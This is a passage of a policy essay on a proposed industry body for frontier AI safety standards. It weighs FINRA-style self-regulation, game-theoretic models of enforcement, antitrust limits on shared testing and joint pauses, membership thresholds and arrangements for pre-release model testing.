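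FINRA's defenders point out that it has learned from scandals. In 1994 researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC then required a more diverse board for the brokers' regulator, with seats for the public. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. Thomas adds that the SEC has compared self-regulation with other designs and consistently found that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. The SEC is not a neutral judge, since it would have to do much of FINRA's work itself without FINRA. SAFA would also have no government supervisor to require changes, as the SEC did in the odd-eighths case.

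An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch than FINRA does. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* counts more than 3,200 FINRA members against a handful of AI laboratories. Thomas argues that a fraud like Madoff's can go unnoticed among thousands of firms but not among a dozen. This is true of outright fraud, but a small membership also gives each company more influence over the regulator, because SAFA could hardly survive the loss of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, while FINRA could lose any one of its members with little effect.

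### The constitutional problem

FINRA's government powers have also led to legal trouble. The brokerage firm Alpine Securities sued to stop FINRA from expelling it through an expedited process. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member this way before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the expulsion. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party while a case continues, so it did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is lawful.

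The dispute is about the private nondelegation doctrine, which prevents Congress from giving a private body coercive power without government supervision. A private body can help regulate an industry as long as public officials keep the final authority. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes well beyond the Alpine ruling and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. If courts agreed, a copy of FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional too.

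Frazier sees a dilemma in government supervision of a private regulator. Loose supervision may let the regulator exercise public power without being accountable to the public, while tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The dilemma is most serious for decisions that can put a company out of business. A regulator can update its tests every month without going to court and still need an agency's approval for the rare decision to block a model.

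SAFA would be a voluntary association that publishes standards. It would exercise no government power, so it would largely avoid the constitutional problem, but it also could not compel anyone to follow its standards.

### Why a self-regulator investigates too little

FINRA's leniency may come more from its incentives than from the people who run it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents an economic model of a body that polices brokers who might cheat their clients. The body chooses how often to investigate and how heavily to punish in order to make its members as well off as possible.

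Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a laboratory game, and their numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. A broker invests a client's money, which returns either 200 or 20, and only the broker sees which. After a good result, a dishonest broker can report 20 and pocket the other 180. The client can rely on the threat of an investigation, in which a cheat loses everything, or can offer a success fee large enough to make honesty worthwhile. Honesty pays when

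u(fee) ≥ (1 − p) × u(180)

where p is the chance that someone investigates a report of a low return, and u(x) is the value that the broker places on an amount x. The game makes brokers averse to risk by letting u grow with the square root of x. The smallest fee that keeps a broker honest is then (1 − p)² × 180. Without investigations the fee is 180, so the broker takes the entire gain. It falls to about 83 when p is 32 percent, and to about 20 when p is 67 percent.

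Brokers therefore earn more when their own regulator seldom investigates. The regulator will investigate less than clients would choose, but it won't stop altogether, because clients with good alternatives would take their money elsewhere if fees rose too high. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives substantial market power to a group whose members otherwise compete.

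The government can change this by investigating as well. It wants the best result for clients, but each of its investigations costs 40, compared with 10 for the self-regulator, and clients bear the cost. The table gives the payoffs from one version of the game, with the self-regulator's first and the government's second. "Low" means an investigation rate of 32 percent and "high" means 67 percent.

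| Rate the government adds | Self-regulator chooses none | Self-regulator chooses low | Self-regulator chooses high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 17, 7 | 11, 13 |
| Low | 14, 4 | 10, 9 | 0, 10 |
| High | 8, 6 | 0, 7 | 0, 9 |

If the government never investigates, the self-regulator chooses the low rate and gets 17. The outcome changes if the government watches what the self-regulator does and then responds. If the self-regulator chooses the low rate, the government adds its own investigations, because that raises its payoff from 7 to 9, and the self-regulator gets only 10. If the self-regulator does nothing, the government investigates at the high rate and the self-regulator gets 8. If the self-regulator chooses the high rate, the government has no reason to add anything, and the self-regulator gets 11, the most it can now get. It therefore chooses the high rate, and the clients get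 13 instead of 7, although the government never investigates anyone.

Van Koten and Ortmann found that people who played the two regulators behaved as the model predicted. But the threat does not always produce full effort. In two of the eight sets of numbers they worked out, the self-regulator does best by investigating at the low rate and leaving some of the work to the government.

The result also depends on the government being able to see how hard the self-regulator is working. *Self-regulation and meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) changes that assumption by letting the self-regulator announce a high rate of investigation and then carry out a lower one. In the table, once the government has decided to stay out, the self-regulator can raise its payoff from 11 to 17 by quietly switching from the high rate to the low one. A government that expects this will not trust the announcement.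 The only stable outcome is then that the self-regulator does nothing and the government investigates at the high rate, which leaves both worse off than if the announcement had been reliable. Van Koten's experiments also supported this prediction. A fairly modest remedy is to have someone check that the self-regulator does what it announced.

### How far the model fits AI

Several of the model's assumptions carry over to SAFA. SAFA's members would run it, so it would probably serve their interests unless its board were unusually independent. Developers know things about their models that customers can't see. A body with the companies' expertise may also be able to examine models more cheaply than the government. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which Frazier argues that existing government systems can't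 detect the risks of highly capable models well or judge the companies' safeguards.

The threat from the government carries over much less well. In the model, the self-regulator works harder because the government is willing and able to investigate more than the self-regulator would on its own. Trump has said that AI developers should police themselves, and CAISI tests models only by agreement with their developers. SAFA is therefore in the row of the table where the government adds nothing and the self-regulator chooses the low rate. The White House reportedly told the companies that they should agree on standards before the government stepped in any further, which is a kind of threat, and the export controls of June showed that officials can act. But a company can't easily work out how much testing would be enough to prevent a sudden export ban, so the threat gives it little guidance about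 how strict to be.

In the model, the victims are also clients, and only their ability to leave keeps an unsupervised self-regulator from giving up investigations completely. A bystander such as Hugging Face has no business to withdraw, and an AI developer's customers may even prefer lighter testing if it gets them a better AI system sooner. When the people at risk are outside the market, a body that serves its members has less reason to be strict than in the model, and a government that protected only customers would also do too little.

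A broker who cheats a client can pay the money back, but if an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, no fine could reverse it. The damage could also far exceed what the developer is worth. AI rules therefore depend more on tests before release than on investigations afterward.

SAFA's members would have more reason than FINRA's to want each other checked properly. When a broker cheats a client, other brokers lose little, but a serious accident at one AI company could bring harsh laws and public anger on all of them. Thomas adds that the same rule burdens some rivals more than others, so some company will usually benefit from enforcing it. Still, three companies that expect to examine each other's models for years may find it easier to be lenient with one another, especially if no outsider can see the results.

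A later paper, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), shows that a self-regulator's investigations can crowd out the penalties that customers impose by refusing to deal with people they distrust. This benefits the members and may harm the customers. A SAFA certificate could have the same effect if business customers took it as a reason to stop asking their own questions about safety.

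### Designs that keep the government in

Three recent proposals combine private expertise with a government backstop. The oldest is Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Thomas, then a Harvard law student, published another in Lawfare in April 2026 and revised it in July. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a forum post that links to the April article, asks readers for help with details that were still missing. In the third, Frazier proposed splitting FINRA's functions among several smaller bodies.

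| | Thomas | Frazier | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private regulators | One, with industry and independent board members | Several, each specializing in one kind of risk | Several, competing with each other and independent of industry |
| Who takes part | All frontier developers, by law | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Developers that choose to |
| Government's part | Approves rules, hears appeals and can act directly | Existing agencies supervise and control serious sanctions | A commission licenses and audits the private regulators |
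| What a violator faces | Fines, suspension of a model or, in extreme cases, a ban | Sanctions that an agency imposes or reviews | Loss of its protection from some lawsuits |

Thomas argues that rules binding every frontier developer would remove the competitive pressure to weaken safety commitments. Anthropic had dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk must submit the results of further safety tests. If those results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. A developer that released the model anyway would face suspension and fines with the force of federal law.

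The April version gave every member company a seat on the board. By July, Thomas preferred that the members elect fewer industry governors, with two or three more independent governors than industry ones. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of each group. This should keep out anyone the companies consider ignorant or hostile, but it also lets them block a critic they merely find inconvenient.

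The July version comes close to the 2005 model's recommendation. The supervisor could ask the private body for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. It could take enforcement action against a developer if the private body failed to, a threat that makes the self-regulator in the model work harder. Its power to examine and punish the private body would address van Koten's worry about empty announcements. Thomas would build the supervisor out of part of CAISI. Since the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the party in power and relies on the private board for independence. That is a good reason to want a private body, but it also means an administration opposed to regulation could leave the government's powers unused.

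Frazier objects to putting so many powers in one organisation. Under his plan, a body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the capability threshold and a minimum standard for all of them. Private bodies could write standards, test and audit, but an agency would either decide whether to punish a developer or block a model, or promptly review a private body's decision before it took effect. This fits the Alpine ruling better than a single powerful regulator would. But because the same frontier model can write malicious code and answer questions about viruses, its developer would have to satisfy several regulators at once.

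Ball's plan gives developers a reason to volunteer by shielding certified developers from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when someone else misuses their models. Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity, arguing that fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a criminal's calls. The private regulator would audit each developer once a year and could withdraw the protection from one that broke its standards. A developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose it in any case. The protection would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have faced a claim over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

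The idea draws on *Regulatory Markets*, in which Hadfield and Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) proposed that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Competition among regulators may produce better tests, but it may also reward whichever regulator has the weakest requirements. To address this, Ball proposes letting the government revoke a negligent regulator's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Companies would then have a reason to avoid lax regulators and to worry about the other companies using their regulator.

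Thomas doubts that this would work for a regulator with only a few members, because they would put little peer pressure on each other. Officials may hesitate to revoke the license if one developer's failure would strip several careful companies of their protection. The plan also weakens the pressure of liability before anyone knows whether the private standards are any good. Ball suggests possible limits, such as removing the full protection when damage exceeds $500 million, which would matter a great deal for the worst accidents.

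All three plans need legislation to work fully. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) similarly draws on the history of finance to accept a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations, but not as a replacement for public oversight. When Hassabis proposed a voluntary body, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with one, but wanted independent audits and a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

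Thomas describes a way to begin before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organize industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers and protect it from antitrust claims. The new body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from developers that did not follow them. SAFA could take this route without changing much of its reported design, but it would still need the administration's cooperation, and a developer with few government customers could ignore the guidelines with little consequence.

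## Who would be covered, and whether rivals may agree on rules

A voluntary body's rules bind only the companies that accept them. SAFA would therefore need a membership agreement to commit developers to its rules and a technical threshold to determine which models need assessment. Li Jia reports that SAFA itself would write the criteria and benchmarks for the threshold. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can run or change because the developer publishes the trained parameters. The terms of membership were still undecided in September.

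The compulsory stage of Hassabis's July proposal would have applied to any developer that crossed its threshold, but SAFA's obligations would apply only to members. An outsider could therefore build a more capable model than any member and have no obligations to SAFA. Meta and the open-weight developers would also have none if their models later reached the threshold, unless they agreed to join.

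SAFA could test an open-weight model from a developer outside SAFA without permission, because anyone can download it, and could publish the results. But the developer could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. SAFA would start with a narrower membership than the Frontier Model Forum, which by Thomas's count included every major frontier laboratory except Musk's xAI in April.

### Where to draw the line

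For a regulator created by law, Thomas suggested thresholds based on computing power, revenue and research spending. These are fairly easy to check, and developers can tell in advance whether the rules will apply to them. But they measure danger only indirectly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has said that the cost of building a competitive model appears to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. If he is right, a spending threshold set today will miss dangerous models built cheaply a few years from now.

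SAFA reportedly plans to use capability benchmarks, which track danger more closely. But nobody can apply them until there is a model to test, and a developer whose model would score just above the threshold has a reason to make it score lower.

SAFA would also have to decide whether "frontier" is relative or absolute. A relative threshold covers the best few models at any time, so it rises as models improve. It would stop covering a model once newer ones had overtaken it, even if the older model could still help someone make a biological weapon. An absolute threshold is fixed at the level of ability where the danger begins, so it would cover more developers every year as that ability became cheaper, including some that could hardly afford the tests.

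The founders would make these choices knowing which competitors would be covered and which would not. In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Mueller and Yoo note that a standards organisation's rules on participation, agenda-setting and voting can significantly influence the standards it produces. They favor private standards for AI as a "second-best" approach, better than the government regulation that is realistically available, and they think good institutional design and government support can limit industry capture. But they are defending open processes in which a range of interested groups take part, which would not describe three companies writing a threshold for themselves and their rivals.

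### What outsiders gain

SAFA's members would pay for tests, wait for the results and sometimes hold back a model. A company outside SAFA would do none of this and could sell to customers who did not want to wait. It would also benefit from the members' caution, since an AI disaster at any company could lead to harsh laws for all of them. This is a free-rider problem, and it gets worse as the rules get stricter. According to Thomas, the same competitive pressure led OpenAI to cut its safety testing time before earlier releases.

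Open-weight models limit how long a members-only rule could keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to eight months. Suppose SAFA's members discover in January that their newest models can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack, and agree not to release them without strong safeguards. If that lag holds, an open-weight model with the same ability will appear between May and September, and its users will be able to remove whatever safeguards it has.

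A delay of four to eight months is still useful. Software companies could use it to fix the flaws the new models had found, and a 30-day test would take only an eighth to a quarter of it. A permanent restriction would require developers outside SAFA, or their governments, to cooperate.

The estimate is a year old, and the gap in a particular dangerous skill may differ from the gap in general ability. Holding models back could also lengthen the gap, because some followers learn from the leaders' products. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese actors from replicating their work. But a closed developer outside SAFA may be much less than four months behind. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not among the reported founders.

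Customers could lead some outside developers to join SAFA. Mueller and Yoo point out that market forces, rather than state mandates, drive the adoption of private standards. If banks and hospitals would buy only models with a SAFA certificate, developers that wanted their business would have a good reason to join, though this would have little effect on a developer that gives its model away.

The founders could put more pressure on other developers to join by refusing to deal with those that don't. Google, for instance, rents computing power to other AI developers and could refuse to rent it to those outside SAFA. But competitors that agree to cut off a rival risk a lawsuit over a group boycott, so SAFA's strongest private means of preventing free riding may be illegal. A law like the one that makes FINRA membership compulsory would address both problems by requiring every developer to join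 and authorizing the cooperation.

### Whether the standards would protect the founders

The opposite worry is that SAFA would burden outsiders too much. Li Jia reports that some people fear it could become a barrier to entry, and that competitors, especially open-source developers, would struggle to take part in writing the standards.

The usual economic argument is that testing has a large fixed cost. Examining a model thoroughly costs about the same whether its developer has a billion customers or a thousand. The figures in this table are illustrative. The small developer in it adapted an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch.

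| Illustrative figures | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of developing the model | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Testing bill | $10 million | $10 million |
| Testing as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 20% |
| Testing as a share of development cost | 0.5% | 50% |

The same bill takes 400 times as large a share of the small developer's revenue. A delay would also hurt the small developer more, because the large one has other products to sell while it waits.

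Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance does little to keep competitors out. That is true of the large developer in the table, and of any rival that trains a frontier model from scratch. A capability threshold would spare most other companies the expense. For example, a startup that sells a scheduling assistant to dentists would never pay for a biological weapons test. But a company's small size is a poor reason to leave a dangerous model untested.

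This reply fails when a small developer can cross the threshold cheaply, as the one in the table does. Its model may need the test, but the bill could put it out of business. SAFA could avoid this by charging fees in proportion to revenue or by paying for tests from a common fund, though the founders would then subsidize their competitors. The reply also fails if the threshold is set below the level at which models become dangerous, or if buyers treat the certificate as a general mark of quality. A developer with a harmless model would then have to choose between paying for tests it didn't need and losing sales.

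Ferguson raised the same suspicion on 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown. He said companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

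His objection applies more to SAFA combined with a law than to SAFA alone, which couldn't keep a startup's product off the market. The danger to competition would grow if Congress later copied SAFA's standards into law, or if so many customers demanded its certificate that a developer couldn't do business without one. Unfortunately, the same changes would also do the most to solve the free-rider problem.

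### Antitrust law and standards bodies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies to agreements, so a company that makes a decision alone does not violate it. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Private plaintiffs who win can collect treble damages (three times their losses).

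Courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason, because standards can help buyers compare products and avoid unsafe ones. A standards body can still be liable under antitrust law, as two Supreme Court cases show.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for a scheme by men who had acted with its apparent authority, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The society published a safety code for boilers that most states had adopted. Hydrolevel sold a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading maker of such devices was vice chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. He and his colleagues helped arrange an inquiry about devices of Hydrolevel's type, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply that cast doubt on their safety.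 The competitor's salesmen used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

SAFA would face a similar risk. Its founders employ many of the people best able to write and interpret its tests, and it would sometimes have to judge models made by the founders' competitors. If a Google engineer on a SAFA committee helped produce an unfounded warning about a rival's model, SAFA could be liable along with Google. The case also gives SAFA reason to be careful about publishing test results on outsiders' models, since it would need to show that it had tested them fairly.

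*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) was a dispute over the National Electrical Code, a private code that many state and local governments adopted into law. A manufacturer proposed that the code allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association behind the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel conduit makers argued that they had followed the association's rules and that antitrust law allows companies to lobby governments together. The Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to a vote in a private association whose members had an economic interest in the result.

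The three companies can therefore ask Congress for a strict law with little antitrust risk, but writing the same rule themselves is riskier. They could not rely on the lobbying protection just because they hoped governments would later adopt SAFA's standards. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition when they are based on objective expert judgment and the procedures prevent members with a stake in the outcome from biasing them.

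Congress gave standards bodies some antitrust protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason, and the body can limit its liability to actual damages by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC. The protection covers writing standards and using them to check products, so it could apply to much of SAFA's reported work.

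To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. SAFA might not meet these conditions if its three founders controlled it or if it opened without an appeals process. Even if it did qualify, the law protects the organisation and not the companies that take part in it, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face treble damages. The law also does not protect agreements to fix prices or divide up a market.

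### Shared tests and joint delays

Antitrust risk depends mostly on what the members agree to do after a test. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares the antitrust risk of several versions of a pause. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wrote it after Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The table lists these versions alongside two kinds of cooperation that are closer to SAFA's reported tasks.

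| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Members use the same tests, and each decides what to do about its own results | Usually low, if the tests are fair to competitors |
| Members exchange detailed results on unreleased models | Uncertain; it depends on what they share and who sees it |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Substantial, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
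| Members formally agree to pause together | High; a court may treat the agreement as illegal per se |

A formal pause is risky because it limits output. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that Felstead discusses, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it. The other developers are notified and pause work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger. One company's bad result therefore keeps another company's product off the market. Felstead points out that commitments, notices, verification and penalties would make the pause more effective but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

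A court that applied the rule of reason might still reject safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, since AI disasters could harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation.

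SAFA would have a better argument if it said that published test results improve competition by helping buyers see which models are safe. The ban on bidding, by contrast, left engineers' clients with less information to choose with.

A rule barring members from releasing a model until it passes a test would fall between a shared test and a joint delay. Such a rule restricts output, but courts can judge it under the rule of reason if it is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. A rule that delayed each model only for the length of its own test would be easier to defend than an agreement to release nothing before spring. SAFA's four reported tasks do not include coordinating a slowdown, although Hassabis's July proposal allowed for one.

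According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department has argued that sharing information can violate section 1 even without proof of an agreement to fix prices, and even when companies share only aggregated data. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warned that another safety alliance of technology companies, which planned to share sensitive information and best practices, risked violating section 1's ban on combinations in restraint of trade.

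OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. The companies may instead have wanted to protect their secrets. The International Center for Law & Economics repeated Felstead's point in a comment to the antitrust agencies, but the comment relied on Felstead's article, so it is not separate evidence.

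Testing before release would require developers to share more sensitive information. SAFA could reduce the risk by having an outside tester receive the model and not tell the other members its details, price or planned release date.

### The agencies and the first lawsuit

The companies have asked for clearer rules, and for a time the antitrust agencies seemed willing to provide them. The agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, but in February 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into possible new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked for safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, proposed that the agencies presume that joint AI research is good for competition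 when the partners limit it to activities such as research, testing and validation. Neither group asked that companies be allowed to delay products.

In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told a Semafor conference that he was open to "creative solutions" but that the division's core mission included "cracking down on unlawful collaborations". The administration took a harder tone once the companies began to talk about a slowdown. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the companies as seeking a broad exemption from Congress and federal regulators. Amodei had asked in his essay only for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations.

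Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed its own structure for safety talks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also doubts that the companies need a waiver for all of their joint work, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

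Before it opens, SAFA could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on its testing rules. In such a letter, the department says how it views a proposed collaboration. A favorable answer would be reassuring, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They argue that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs are seeking treble damages and an injunction.

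The complaint relies on public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei's essay is the alleged offer, and the other executives' responses are the alleged acceptance. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk. They also cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and Lehane's confirmation the next day that the companies had been working together for weeks. Lehane was talking about a joint standards body, so the discussions that led to SAFA are already part of an antitrust case.

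The plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement. Several executives can support the same idea in public without promising each other anything. Altman's remark about not waiting referred to giving people confidence in safety, not to a common release schedule. Evidence that the companies had exchanged plans to delay particular models would make the case much stronger.

The plaintiffs object to what their complaint calls a "shortcut", in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their position leaves room for common tests, provided that each developer makes its own release decisions.

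The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors on 17 November whether a joint slowdown needs special protection, which was still in dispute. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. A more limited option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research ventures protections similar to those in the 2004 law but excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress allow such restrictions when they demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review.

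The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves, but that instruction would be a weak defense in court. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were liable for fixing prices even if government officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it.

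## Writing standards, testing models and reporting incidents

Most of SAFA's reported plan consists of common tests, which antitrust law treats more leniently than joint delays. Members would turn their safety promises into written practices, let a third party test each new model before its release, compare the results with a threshold, and report incidents afterward. The standards would be voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a summary of the September news in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. At each stage, SAFA would depend on information that its members could withhold.

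### From a promise to a written practice

Most leading developers already have a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by March 2025. The policies describe how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and reduce those risks, for example by securing its systems and adding safeguards to the released product.

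A usable testing standard has to specify which version of a model to test, when, for how long and with which tools, as well as who can hold the model back. Suppose two developers each promise to test every new model for dangerous hacking abilities and add safeguards where necessary. Both could say they had kept the promise even if one spent three weeks testing the finished model, with the tools a real attacker would have, before letting its own staff use it, while the other spent two days on an earlier version shortly before the public release.

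Existing policies are often vague on these points. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules, found that the companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, "genuinely independent audits" and clear authority to make decisions. SAFA could fill these gaps without government help, since the companies only have to agree on the wording and follow it. But the Frontier Model Forum already has a mandate to identify best practices and support standards development, so SAFA would add little unless its standards were more specific and someone checked that companies followed them.

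Mueller and Yoo distinguish technical standards, such as a uniform procedure for testing reliability, from management standards, which set out how an organisation should be structured and run. SAFA would need both, because a good test of a model's hacking ability achieves little if the results go to a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

A private body could also write these standards faster than the traditional organisations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) explains that international standards require a long search for consensus and are reviewed only every few years. They also record best practices that an industry has developed over decades, and frontier AI developers have not had that much time. By contrast, a company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it becomes inconvenient. SAFA could revise its standards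 every few months and still require its members to give notice and reasons before changing their own frameworks.

The founders' engineers would have to write much of the standards, because they know which tests no longer reveal anything and which safeguards users have learned to get around. Much of that knowledge is in results their employers have never published. But a standard that all three founders must accept may require no more than the least careful of them already does. An outsider who suspected this would have trouble proving it without the unpublished results.

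Private standards have worked well for the internet, and Mueller and Yoo draw on that record. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote many of the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership, and anyone can join its discussions. Faults are also easier to notice in internet standards than in safety standards. Computers fail to exchange data when a protocol is faulty, so their makers soon find out, whereas models pass a safety test that is too easy, and nobody may notice the fault until there is an accident.

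### Who would run the tests

Reports differ on whether SAFA would test models itself. In mid-September, CNN said the planned organisation would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Ten days later, The Information reported that the question was still open, according to Li Jia's summary.

If SAFA ran the tests, it could treat every model alike and build a permanent staff. But each member would have to hand its unreleased models to an organisation it governs with its closest rivals. SAFA's employees would also sometimes have to fail models made by the founders, who pay their salaries. Outside testers would be under less of that pressure if developers could not simply choose a lenient one, which would depend partly on how SAFA certified auditors.

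Using several testers also has a practical advantage because they have different specialties. METR specializes in testing whether models can copy themselves and act on their own, and the British start-up Apollo Research specializes in testing for deception. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards, according to an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

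Any tester needs the model, preferably including a version without its usual safeguards, along with computing power and enough time. It also needs to know whether the developer trained the model on questions similar to those in the test. The developer controls all of this, so it can keep its promise to allow outside testing and still give the tester a weaker version of the model or only a few days to test it.

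Testers need enough time because serious failures may be rare. Suppose each attempt to get round a safeguard has an independent 1 in 200 chance of success. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 61 percent chance of seeing no failure (0.995 to the power of 100). With 600 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 percent. If a short test misses the flaw, some of the model's millions of users will find it after release.

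Voluntary access has produced useful results in Britain. The UK institute has no power to bind companies, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to share models with it before deployment. CEPA reports that the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. It was also the only non-American tester to get access to Anthropic's Mythos when the company thought the model too dangerous to release, and it published its evaluation within a week. CEPA's article comes from a writer who held a Google-funded fellowship, which may explain some of the writer's favorable view of voluntary testing, but the results show that outsiders can find dangers that a developer has missed.

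### What CAISI does, and what it lacks

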